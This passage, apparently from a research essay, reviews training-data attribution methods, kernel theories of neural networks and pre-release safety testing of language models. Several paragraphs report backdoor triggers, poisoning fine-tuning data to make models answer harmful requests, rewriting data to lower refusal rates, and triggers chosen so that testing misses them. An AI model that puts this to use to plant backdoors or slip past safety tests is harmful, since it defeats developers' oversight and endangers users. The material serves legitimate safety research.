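The original datamodels, from 2022, made predictions of this kind very accurately. Ilyas and colleagues took halves of CIFAR-10 that they had not used for fitting, trained 100 networks on each and averaged their outputs on each test picture. The datamodels' predictions correlated with these averages at above 0.99. In a harder test, they removed hand-picked groups of 10 to 1,280 training pictures, which left a training set quite unlike a random half. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was still 0.98 on CIFAR-10, and it was 0.94 on a dataset of satellite images.

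The researchers also used datamodels to look for fragile predictions. For each of 300 test pictures, they searched for a small group of training pictures whose removal would make networks misclassify the test picture on average. For a fifth of the test pictures, removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training pictures was enough. The best alternative search method needed more than 600. Retraining confirmed the datamodels' answer for over 90 percent of the 300 pictures.

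The figure of 0.99 depends on averaging over 100 networks. This evens out the chance differences between networks, which come from random starting parameters and a random order of examples. Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two sources of error in a prediction $\hat f$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f).$$

A better attribution method can reduce $(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2$ but not $\text{Var}(f)$, which comes from the randomness of training. People often want to know about one particular model, such as the one they have deployed. MAGIC therefore fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, which makes the variance zero, and estimates what that same training run would have produced with different data.

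MAGIC's predictions are almost exact in these conditions. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an average LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they removed 1 percent of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, its LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were also about the right size. They become less accurate as more data is removed, and are visibly worse at 20 percent, because MAGIC extends a straight line from the original training set.

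MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

MAGIC predicts almost perfectly how a new training set would change a model's behaviour on a given query, but this helps little in predicting behaviour on a new query. Even with near-perfect scores for a thousand queries, the calculation has to be run again for the next one.

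*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the randomness of training as part of what attribution should predict. Training on a dataset yields a distribution of outputs for a query, and an example is influential if removing it changes that distribution. Removal may change the mean, which the LDS captures, but it may also change the spread. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average output the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models' outputs vary widely, so a method that considers only averages would miss the neighbour.

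Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested averaging in practice, by removing 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that influence functions marked as harmful to an image classifier and then retraining it. Choosing the pictures separately for each random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices in a run) improved accuracy, but choosing them by scores averaged over ten seeds improved it more. They explain that even with a fixed seed, a small change to the data can lead training to quite different parameters, which an estimate made around the old parameters cannot predict.

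This is consistent with MAGIC's success on fixed runs, because the conditions differed. MAGIC differentiates through an entire training process chosen for its smoothness, and its best results are for removing 1 percent of the data. The pruning experiment used ordinary influence functions and removed 10 percent. Most models in use today were not trained in a way designed to suit MAGIC, so a claim about what the data did to one of those models is weaker than a claim about the average.

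### The leave-one-out dispute

Earlier experiments on neural networks often found almost no correlation between influence scores and the results of leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting one example, training again and comparing the outputs. Sceptics therefore dispute the common description of influence functions as a substitute for this retraining that needs less compute. They also object that the derivation assumes training reaches a single minimum, which is not true of large networks, and that pushing a trained network away from an example it has already learned is different from never having shown it the example.

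On this view, influence functions need another justification, and the usual evidence does not provide one. The top-ranked passages may look sensible even if the scores predict nothing. Using the scores to find mislabelled examples shows that they can identify odd data, but not that they can predict what a retrained model would do.

Bae and colleagues offered a replacement in 2022. They argued that for neural networks, influence functions approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained parameters $\theta_s$ and asks for the parameters that minimise

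$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta_s)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z_k;\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2.$$

$D$ measures how far the outputs on the training data have moved from their original values. With a negative $\epsilon$, the new parameters should do worse on example $z_k$ while keeping the other outputs, and the parameters, close to the originals. In the ridge example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\epsilon = -1$, this gives exactly the same answer as retraining without the trigger example, but in a neural network the two can differ.

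*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, adopts this more modest reading. It treats a sentence's influence as how the trained model's grammatical preferences change when that sentence is given extra weight, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues defend the original reading, writing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Deleting one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models very slightly, while random differences between runs are large, so comparing single runs will show a correlation near zero even if the method is right. When they retrained with many seeds and averaged the results, the average predicted effects correlated clearly with the average actual effects. They also derived influence functions without assuming a single minimum.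 The exact derivative of the training process approaches the influence-function formula under certain conditions, chiefly that training settles into some local minimum quickly enough.

Noise probably doesn't explain all of the error, however. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed the differences between runs by leaving an example out of a single training step and replaying everything else. They tested methods that follow the steps of training, as MAGIC does, instead of assuming that it reached a minimum. The rank correlation between the scores and the true effects still ranged from 0.09 for one image classifier to 0.84 for GPT-2.

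Much of the error arose because existing formulas assume that training moves the parameters straight along the gradient. Most modern models instead use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step based on earlier ones. Correcting for this raised the best GPT-2 result from 0.48 to 0.84. The estimates got worse with larger training steps and with more training after the omitted example. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, the correlation with the correction applied was 0.67 with the smallest steps and 0.28 with the largest.

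The sceptics are right that nobody should read an influence score as the known result of deleting a document. The noise argument supports a claim about averages over many retrained models. That may be enough for someone choosing data, but it is less help to an investigator who wants to know why one deployed model behaved as it did. The reversal-curse forecast shows that the scores can still sometimes support a correct prediction, but it concerned a pattern across many made-up sentences and did not depend on any one score being accurate.

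### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

Developers usually want to get a different model by changing the few percent of the data with the most extreme scores, and rarely care about a single example. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested such changes in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), using four open-weight language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour they studied was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used 300 such questions to score the fine-tuning data, selected the 2.5 percent of examples with the highest scores and the 2.5 percent with the lowest, and retrained the models with the selected examples either deleted or given double weight.

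Influence functions predict that doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples will make abstention more common, and that deleting them will make it less common. Neither happened reliably. The effects were unstable during training, sometimes went in the wrong direction, and remained erratic at other weights.

The researchers then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers. Training on rewritten answers that were abstentions made the models abstain more, and training on ones that attempted the question made them abstain less. These effects were much larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. The scores had therefore identified useful examples to rewrite, even though the change they are supposed to predict had not appeared. They could not have predicted the effect of rewriting, because a new answer has a different gradient from the old one.

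A test on refusals of harmful requests, using the largest model, gave a similar result. The unmodified model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a benchmark where higher scores are safer. Rewriting the examples with the highest attribution scores to encourage compliance lowered this to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it only to 0.631. Deleting the highest-scoring examples lowered it only slightly, to 0.825. On a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, however, rewriting the highest-scoring examples was hardly more effective than rewriting random ones, lowering the score from 0.792 to 0.334 compared with 0.346.

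High-scoring examples may not be the relevant ones. Li and colleagues, whose 2024 tests of influence functions were discouraging overall, fine-tuned models on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. This raised the success rate of harmful requests to Llama 2 from 0.24 percent to about 90 percent. When they tried to trace harmful replies to training examples, influence functions ranked a harmful example first at most 7.3 percent of the time, while comparing the model's internal representations of the texts did so 97.7 percent of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the problem lies partly in how influence is defined, because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

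In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from pretraining. They retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, covering grammar and factual knowledge, and compared three versions of influence functions. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical feature or fact in question. It is therefore risky to conclude that the model learned the behaviour from whatever the top-ranked texts have in common.

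### From small models to large ones

Retraining one of the largest models a hundred times to check its attribution scores is impractical. If data affected small and large models similarly, a developer could run the experiments on small models and forecast the effect on a large one before training it.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes, from 40 to 760 million parameters, on ten different kinds of data and measured their loss on six test sets. Data that lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model generally also lowered the loss of the 760-million-parameter model, which used 175 times as much computing power. This held even on some tests where the small model did no better than guessing. The losses of the smallest models, which used 1/370 as much computing power as the largest, were a poor guide to the largest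 model's losses on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but a good one on the other four.

Khaddaj and colleagues then computed attribution scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the outputs of a large one. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, scores from the large classifier had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from classifiers a thousand times smaller had an LDS of 0.19. The small classifiers' scores were almost as predictive as the large one's, but both LDS values are low. Khaddaj and colleagues blame this on current methods and the randomness of retraining.

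A developer could therefore pick an input, study small models, and predict how a change in the data would affect the output on that input of a large model that does not yet exist. The developer would still need to have the input. It is also unclear how far the result extends to more complex behaviour. In the shutdown study, a developer who looked only at the smallest model's top passages would have been wrong about which texts influenced the largest model.

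### Steering pretraining

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to guide training with attribution. Researchers would use document rankings to find a general property of helpful or harmful data, test that property by changing the data, and then apply it to new documents without computing new scores. They accept that a document's past contribution is a poor measure of its future value. A model may have nothing left to learn from the text that first taught it a skill, and text that was useless early on may become useful once the model knows more. A ranking is also specific to the training run that produced it.

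Their main example is an earlier experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Deleting the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Deleting half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. The document scores failed to separate toxic passages from common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and suppressed only about 2 percent of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for the larger ones.

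That worked much better than deletion by rank, and it came from working out why the scores were high. But the larger models trained on the same text, with the same tokens marked, so the experiment doesn't show whether the property would identify harmful tokens in a new collection. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a lightweight classifier might do as well once the compute used to calculate influence is counted. They report no new experiments, and say they would be refuted if rules derived from attribution failed to beat simpler ways of selecting data on new text with the same total compute.

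If the proposal works, attribution would produce knowledge about training data that applies beyond the queries used to obtain it. A developer could then judge a document that no model has trained on. But the toxicity study began with prompts chosen to elicit toxic text, because the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to remove.

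## Can a kernel formula describe behaviour on every input at once?

Matlin and colleagues hope to apply a lesson from a few queries to new data. Kernel theory might give us a stronger result, a formula that covers a model's output on every input and can be studied without choosing one. The ridge model already has such a formula, because its representer weights are fixed numbers and its kernel is the dot product. If neural networks had such formulas, with kernels we could write down, an investigator could anticipate behaviour from the training examples and their weights, without computing scores for any particular input. The narrower version of premise 3 would then be false.

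### One training point and two kernels

Suppose the training set is a single input, $x = 1$, with the target $y = 1$, and the model has to fit it exactly. A kernel model's prediction is then

$$f(x) = \alpha\, k(x, 1), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{k(1,1)}.$$

A Gaussian kernel of width 1 is $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, which equals 1 when the inputs are the same and falls towards zero as they move apart. A linear kernel is $k(x,x') = xx'$. Both give $k(1,1) = 1$, so the training point has a weight of 1 in both models. But at $x = 4$, the Gaussian model predicts $e^{-9/2} \approx 0.011$ and the linear model predicts 4.

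Attribution on the training input doesn't distinguish the two models either. In both, the training point's representer value at $x = 1$ is 1, and deleting the point lowers the output there from 1 to 0. Only the kernel determines the models' outputs away from the data.

Once we know the kernel, we can describe a model's output over whole ranges of inputs without running the model. The Gaussian model's output is always between 0 and 1, and is below 0.02 for every $x$ above 4. The linear model's output is above 100 for every $x$ above 100.

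### Very wide networks

A neural network's kernel comes from its gradients. A small training step on the example $x_i$ changes the output on a query $q$ by an amount proportional to

$$\Theta(q, x_i) = \nabla_\theta f(q;\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta).$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this product its name. In an ordinary network it is random at the start and changes as the parameters move. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with a suitable scaling of the parameters, both effects disappear as the layers become infinitely wide. The kernel approaches a fixed function, which we can build up one layer at a time:

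$$\Theta^{(1)} = \Sigma^{(1)}, \qquad \Theta^{(\ell+1)} = \Theta^{(\ell)}\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)} + \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}.$$

$\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ measures how strongly the untrained network's outputs on two inputs vary together at layer $\ell$. The same calculation gives $\dot\Sigma^{(\ell)}$ if it uses the slope of the nonlinearity (the function each unit applies) instead of its value. Someone who knows the network's design and the spread of its starting parameters can therefore write down the kernel before seeing any training data. If the network's initial output is zero and it trains to convergence with squared loss, the training set alone determines the weights $\alpha_i$ in $f(q) = \sum_i \alpha_i \Theta(q, x_i)$.

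We can work this out for the single training point, using a network with no constant terms and one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The kernel is $xx'$ if the two inputs have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The infinitely wide network trained on $x = 1$ returns 4 at $x = 4$, like the linear model, but returns 0 at $x = -4$. If we add a second training point at $x = -1$ with the target −1, the network returns $x$ everywhere.

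Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that such straight lines are the general rule for infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer and squared loss. As we move away from the origin in any direction $v$,

$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

and the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. The networks consequently failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did extrapolate linear functions if the training data extended in every direction from the origin, as our points at 1 and −1 do.

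This is a forecast about inputs that nobody has queried, but its scope is narrow. It gives the shape of the output far from the data, while the slope $\beta_v$ still depends on the training set and the direction. It also applies only to inputs reached by scaling up another input indefinitely. Scaling makes sense for a speed or a price, but a prompt with an odd phrase is not a larger version of an ordinary prompt. If poisoned training examples contain the phrase, the prompt may not be far from the data.

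Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the theorem doesn't automatically extend to the smoother units in most language models. They trained small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the output still grew roughly in a straight line on both sides of that range, and at $x = 200$ it was about 1,100, when the target was 40,000. With sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, the network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

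Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, for high-dimensional inputs such as pictures and text, predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction a model could make if it ignored the input. For a classifier, that means giving each label a probability close to its frequency in the training data. The pattern held on eight datasets, but not for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to cause mistakes. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with straight-line growth by noting that many networks bound their outputs or rescale their internal signals, so their outputs cannot grow without limit. Both patterns support rough forecasts without a query, but they help little with inputs that an attacker has chosen.

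### Networks that learn features

The neural tangent kernel stays fixed in a very wide network because each parameter barely moves during training. In an ordinary network, the parameters can move a long way, and the kernel can change with them. Suppose a model's output is $uvx$, where $u$ and $v$ are parameters that both start at 0.1. Its tangent kernel is $(u^2 + v^2)\,xx'$, or $0.02\,xx'$ at the start. Training on $x = 1$, $y = 1$ raises both parameters to 1, and the kernel becomes $2xx'$, a hundred times larger. Only the kernel's scale changes in this model, but in a larger network its shape can change too, so that two inputs that began as unrelated end up similar.

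*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) calls the absence of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of the neural tangent kernel as a model of real networks. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) shows that pretraining is futile in the fixed-kernel limit, because fine-tuning a pretrained network gives the same result as fine-tuning a randomly initialized one. Language models depend heavily on pretraining, so this limit cannot describe how they behave after fine-tuning.

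Not everyone agrees that the theory falls short because it lacks feature learning. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that infinitely many frozen features already include the ones a network would need to learn. In Sernau's experiments, fixed-kernel models did worse than finite networks even when feature learning was disabled in the finite networks. Sernau attributes part of this gap to weak optimisers, and a new infinite-width limit based on an Adam-like optimiser closed it. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that even the fixed-kernel regime has meaningful features that change during training. Even if these arguments justify expecting more from fixed-kernel models, an investigator still needs to know whether a particular trained network behaves like one. According to the lectures *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), practical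 networks often operate far from the fixed-kernel limit.

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that, in two different training settings, infinitely wide networks that learn features are also kernel machines, but with kernels that depend on the training data. These kernels had lower test loss than fixed kernels on benchmark datasets. Finding one requires solving a set of equations numerically for the particular dataset, because the network's design alone is not enough to determine it.

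### Kernels from the training run

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, drops the assumption of great width and follows the training run itself. If the steps are very small, the chain rule gives the rate at which the output on $q$ changes:

$$\frac{df(q)}{dt} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} L'_i(t)\; \nabla f(q;\theta_t) \cdot \nabla f(x_i;\theta_t),$$

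where $L'_i$ is the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the model's output there. Adding up these changes from the start of training to the end gives

$$f(q) = f_0(q) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(q)\, K(q, x_i), \qquad K(q,x_i) = \int \nabla f(q;\theta_t) \cdot \nabla f(x_i;\theta_t)\, dt.$$

$K$ is the path kernel, and $f_0$ is the model before training. The result applies to a network of any width or design, including one that learns features. But Domingos notes that the weights depend on the query. Each weight is an average of $-L'_i$ over training, in which moments count more when the example and the query had similar gradients. Computing the kernel also requires the query's gradient at every moment of training. An investigator must therefore pick a query before calculating anything, and the calculation takes far more computation than running the model.

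Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect store their training examples and match each query against them, which casts doubt on the idea that they discover new features. I partly disagree with this reading, because the gradients in the path kernel change as the network trains, so the kernel includes whatever features the network has learned.

 The formula leaves open how that kernel behaves on unseen inputs.

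Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove both the need for tiny steps and the dependence of the weights on the query. For each actual training step $s$, they hold the training gradients at their values at the start of the step and average the query's gradient along the straight line to the next set of parameters:

$$f(q) = b + \sum_{s}\sum_{i} a_{i,s} \int_0^1 \nabla f(q;\theta_s(t)) \cdot \nabla f(x_i;\theta_s)\, dt.$$

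The weight $a_{i,s}$ is the step size times $-L'_i$ at the start of the step, so it doesn't depend on $q$. The constant $b$ doesn't depend on $q$ either if the untrained network gives the same output for every input. Bell and colleagues ensure this by setting the network's last layer to zero. For classifiers with the usual loss, they reduce the weights further, to one set for the whole run.

In a test on artificial data with three classes, the formula reproduced the network's outputs to within machine precision, but the algorithm needs the test point as an input. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues computed the test point's gradient at 200 positions within every training step, because using one position per step gave a poor match. The formula is therefore exact for every input, but the kernel's value at a particular input is unknown until someone supplies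 that input and computes it.

Both path-kernel formulas hold for every network trained in this way, whether safe or backdoored, so neither formula alone can rule out a behaviour that such training might produce.

### The same data and different behaviour

Real training runs can differ away from the data much as the two kernel models do. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary test pictures (standard deviation 0.1 percentage points) and 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated versions (standard deviation 2.4 points). A copy's accuracy on the ordinary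 pictures poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average infectious period $D$. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data, however precise, determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with an infectious period of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 per day with a period of 2 days. But at the peak, about 30 percent of the population is infected in the first case and about 5 percent in the second.

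D'Amour and colleagues also analysed networks with a random, frozen first layer and a trained second layer. As the networks and datasets grow, two networks with different random first layers reach the same test error, but their predictions differ about as much as that error allows. A small shift in the inputs can roughly triple either network's error while hardly affecting the other's. The data and the general design are therefore not enough to predict how a particular network will respond to such a shift.

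Later work has extended this idea. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 pretraining runs of small language models, nine seeds for each of five sizes, so that researchers can study how the seed affects a model. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) applies the idea to copies made by querying a model and training on its answers. Many such copies can agree closely with the original on the queried inputs but diverge elsewhere. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test that would decide between two candidate causal models that fit the same data.

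Underspecification limits what a developer can learn from the training data, but the developer also has the finished model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. Every model reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but improper nesting, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A small group used only the first symbol. They could not have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it misclassifies half of the invalid ones.

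The researchers could usually identify the models that would follow the nesting rule from their attention patterns on ordinary strings alone. These patterns show how much a network draws on each part of its input. So a model's internal workings on familiar inputs can carry information about how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. However, the researchers knew which rules to look for and had built the strings that distinguished them.

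### What a Gaussian-process surrogate can report

Kernels have a more modest use, which is to find inputs where the training data leave the output uncertain. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that gives each input a mean and a variance. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, build one as a stand-in for a trained network, with the tangent kernel at the network's final parameters. The variance that remains at a query after taking the training data into account is

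$$v(q) = k(q,q) - \mathbf{k}_q^\top (\mathbf{K} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_q,$$

where $\mathbf{k}_q$ lists the kernel values between the query and each training input, $\mathbf{K}$ contains those between the training inputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the targets. Tailor and colleagues score a group of examples by how much the uncertainty at the query, measured as entropy, would rise without them.

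With the Gaussian kernel, the variance is 1 at every input before any data. One training point at $x = 1$, with a noise variance of 1, reduces it to 0.5 at $x = 1$ but only to 0.9999 at $x = 4$. With the linear kernel, the same training point halves the variance at every input except zero, however far away. The kernel therefore determines where the surrogate is uncertain as well as what it predicts. For a neural network, computing the variance at an input also requires the gradient there, but not the correct answer. A developer could therefore compute it for a large pool of unlabelled inputs and examine those with the highest values.

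Uncertainty estimates can mislead in either direction. When Bell and colleagues used their exact kernel in a Gaussian process, the uncertainty fell in most directions as inputs moved away from the training data. Rocha and colleagues found the opposite error on an artificial task with a known law. A model that recovered the law could answer 56.3 percent of the distant queries from the training data alone, but distance-based uncertainty measures were highest for those queries.

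The variance formula also does not include the training targets. In the ridge example, with a noise variance of 1, the variance on the triggered query $(1,1)$ is 0.67 whether the trigger example's target is −3, 0 or 3. With nine copies of the trigger example, it falls to 0.27 because the data determine the trigger's effect more precisely. A developer who looked only for high uncertainty would be less likely to notice the backdoor as it grew stronger.

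## Can the inputs that matter be tried in advance?

A developer can't describe a model's behaviour on every input, but can try a great many inputs before release. One program writes plausible requests, the model answers them, and a person or a second model picks out the answers that look wrong. Each bad answer comes with its input, so the developer can run an attribution query on it and look for the training data responsible. Attribution helps with the repair but doesn't have to predict the bad answers, because running the model has already revealed them.

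Attributing outputs in advance works only if the developer tries the inputs that matter. Newer methods need much less compute per query, so a developer can attribute more outputs, but someone still has to choose the inputs.

### Cheaper queries

To attribute 100,000 test inputs to 1,000 training examples, the method from *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* runs the model 200 million times, twice for each pair, but computes no gradients for the test inputs. On the paper's small digit classifier, the method had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.49 and a correlation with leave-one-out retraining of only about 0.02, both comparable to the best existing methods.

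Other researchers have tried to learn influence from records of past training runs. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, built a simulator that takes a planned sequence of training examples and predicts the loss on a test example after every step:

$$L_t = \alpha(c_t)\,L_{t-1} + \beta(c_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the batch of examples used at step $t$. Each training example has two learned numbers, one summed over the batch to give $\alpha$ and the other to give $\beta$. If two examples teach the same thing and each halves the loss, the simulator predicts that the loss falls from 100 to 50 and then to 25, so the later example contributes less. A single additive score per example can't represent this. But the learned numbers apply to only one test example, so 1,000 test examples need 1,000 simulators, each fitted to past losses on its own test example.

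Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models*, removed that restriction by computing the numbers from the text of the training and test examples. Their simulator, GPTfluence, can therefore accept examples it was not trained on. For models fine-tuned on a single task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses was 0.91 on one task and 0.89 on another when only the training examples were new, but −0.02 and 0.12 when only the test examples were new. For models tuned on a mixture of tasks, the correlation did not exceed 0.36 on any kind of new data. The simulator also needs the test example's loss at the start of training, so someone must already have the input and have run a model on it.

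Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, had more success with new test inputs. Their method, AirRep, uses a small encoder to turn each text into a list of 384 numbers. They fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 different subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded the losses on other texts. They then trained the encoder so that the similarity between its lists would rank the subsets in the order given by those losses. On four datasets not used to train the encoder, AirRep had an average LDS of 0.26. The best gradient-based method had 0.18 and needed about 80 times as much computation.

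GPTfluence's poor results on new test inputs therefore don't show that learned influence can never extend to them. But AirRep predicts how different training sets would affect the loss on a text that someone supplies, and an LDS of 0.26 leaves plenty of room for error. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same safety label as the test example. AirRep was right 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for the general-purpose encoder it started from. They suggest that AirRep did worse because its training data contained no harmful content.

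### Records kept during training

A developer can also save work by recording gradients during training and comparing them with a query later. Nautiyal (2026) tested this in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own training replies and is rewarded for good ones. The test software, BehaviorTrace, compresses each recorded gradient into 65,536 numbers.

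Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause. The model first saw ten examples that paired the nonsense words "frobnitz" and "QZXBT". Then, early in reinforcement learning, some replies containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded replies and retraining made the behaviour less common, while removing the same number of randomly chosen replies had no effect. The attribution methods had to find the rewarded replies.

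The methods needed a named target, the gradient of producing "QZXBT". Between 38 and 42 percent of their top-ranked replies were correct, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance, but ranking by the size of the gradient, with no target, matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. The scores had mostly picked out the steps at which any learning took place. Comparisons between individual replies were unstable, and generating a fresh batch of replies from the same model reversed one run's result.

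Nautiyal compared a target built from real replies in which the model had used "QZXBT" with an invented target, made by putting the word at the start of a reply. The gradient of the word itself aligned with the real-reply target in all three runs, with cosines from 0.11 to 0.30. For the invented target, the cosines ranged from −0.11 to about zero. The Astrobia queries showed that a completion no model has given can be informative, but in Nautiyal's experiment, a developer who guessed the exact word and put it in the wrong place would have learned nothing or been misled.

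### What a clean test result means

Suppose the developer draws test inputs at random from the requests that users are likely to make. If each input has probability $p$ of causing a failure, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If a failure has a probability of one in a million, a developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failures ($e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$). Yet in 100 million uses after release, we should expect about 100 failures. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one before release, the developer would need about 3 million tests.

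We can also work backwards from a clean result. If 100,000 tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a result would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^{100{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{100{,}000}.$$

At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that it is.

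The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the judge recognises every failure. A hundred rewordings of one request can give much less information than a hundred different requests. If the judge notices only half the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 100,000. Missed failures are a concern for insecure code, which can look normal.

### When users send something else

The bound also assumes that tests and deployment share a distribution, meaning that each kind of input is as common in one as in the other. Suppose a model fails only on requests that contain a certain phrase, and fails on all of them. The phrase appears in one test request in a million, so 100,000 tests will probably miss it. After release, a popular app begins adding the phrase to its users' requests, and its frequency rises to one in 1,000. The model now fails 100,000 times in 100 million uses, which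 is 33 times the correctly calculated upper bound on the failure rate. If the source of the test requests never contains the phrase, no number of tests drawn from it will find the problem, and an attacker can choose a trigger for that reason.

Developers can reduce this risk by testing on real conversations. In OpenAI's version, called Deployment Simulation, the company takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply, and has the unreleased model write a new one. It then searches the new replies for failures and estimates how common each kind will be. After release, it checks these estimates by taking the same measurements on real traffic.

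*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that simulating deployment gave better estimates than deliberately challenging prompts for six of nine categories of disallowed content. The advantage was greatest where behaviour had changed. Among categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation gave better estimates than the challenging prompts in all four comparisons, and better estimates than the previous model's rates in eight of eleven. Where rates had changed less, it did better in only two of five comparisons with the challenging prompts and three of nine with the previous model's rates.

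The forecasts went wrong more because the simulated environment differed from the real one than because users' conversations had changed. That supports the assumption of a shared distribution, at least for recent conversations and for behaviours common enough to measure. It is little evidence about rare failures, where the method loses resolution, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot use the method because the conversations are private.

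### Forecasts from near misses

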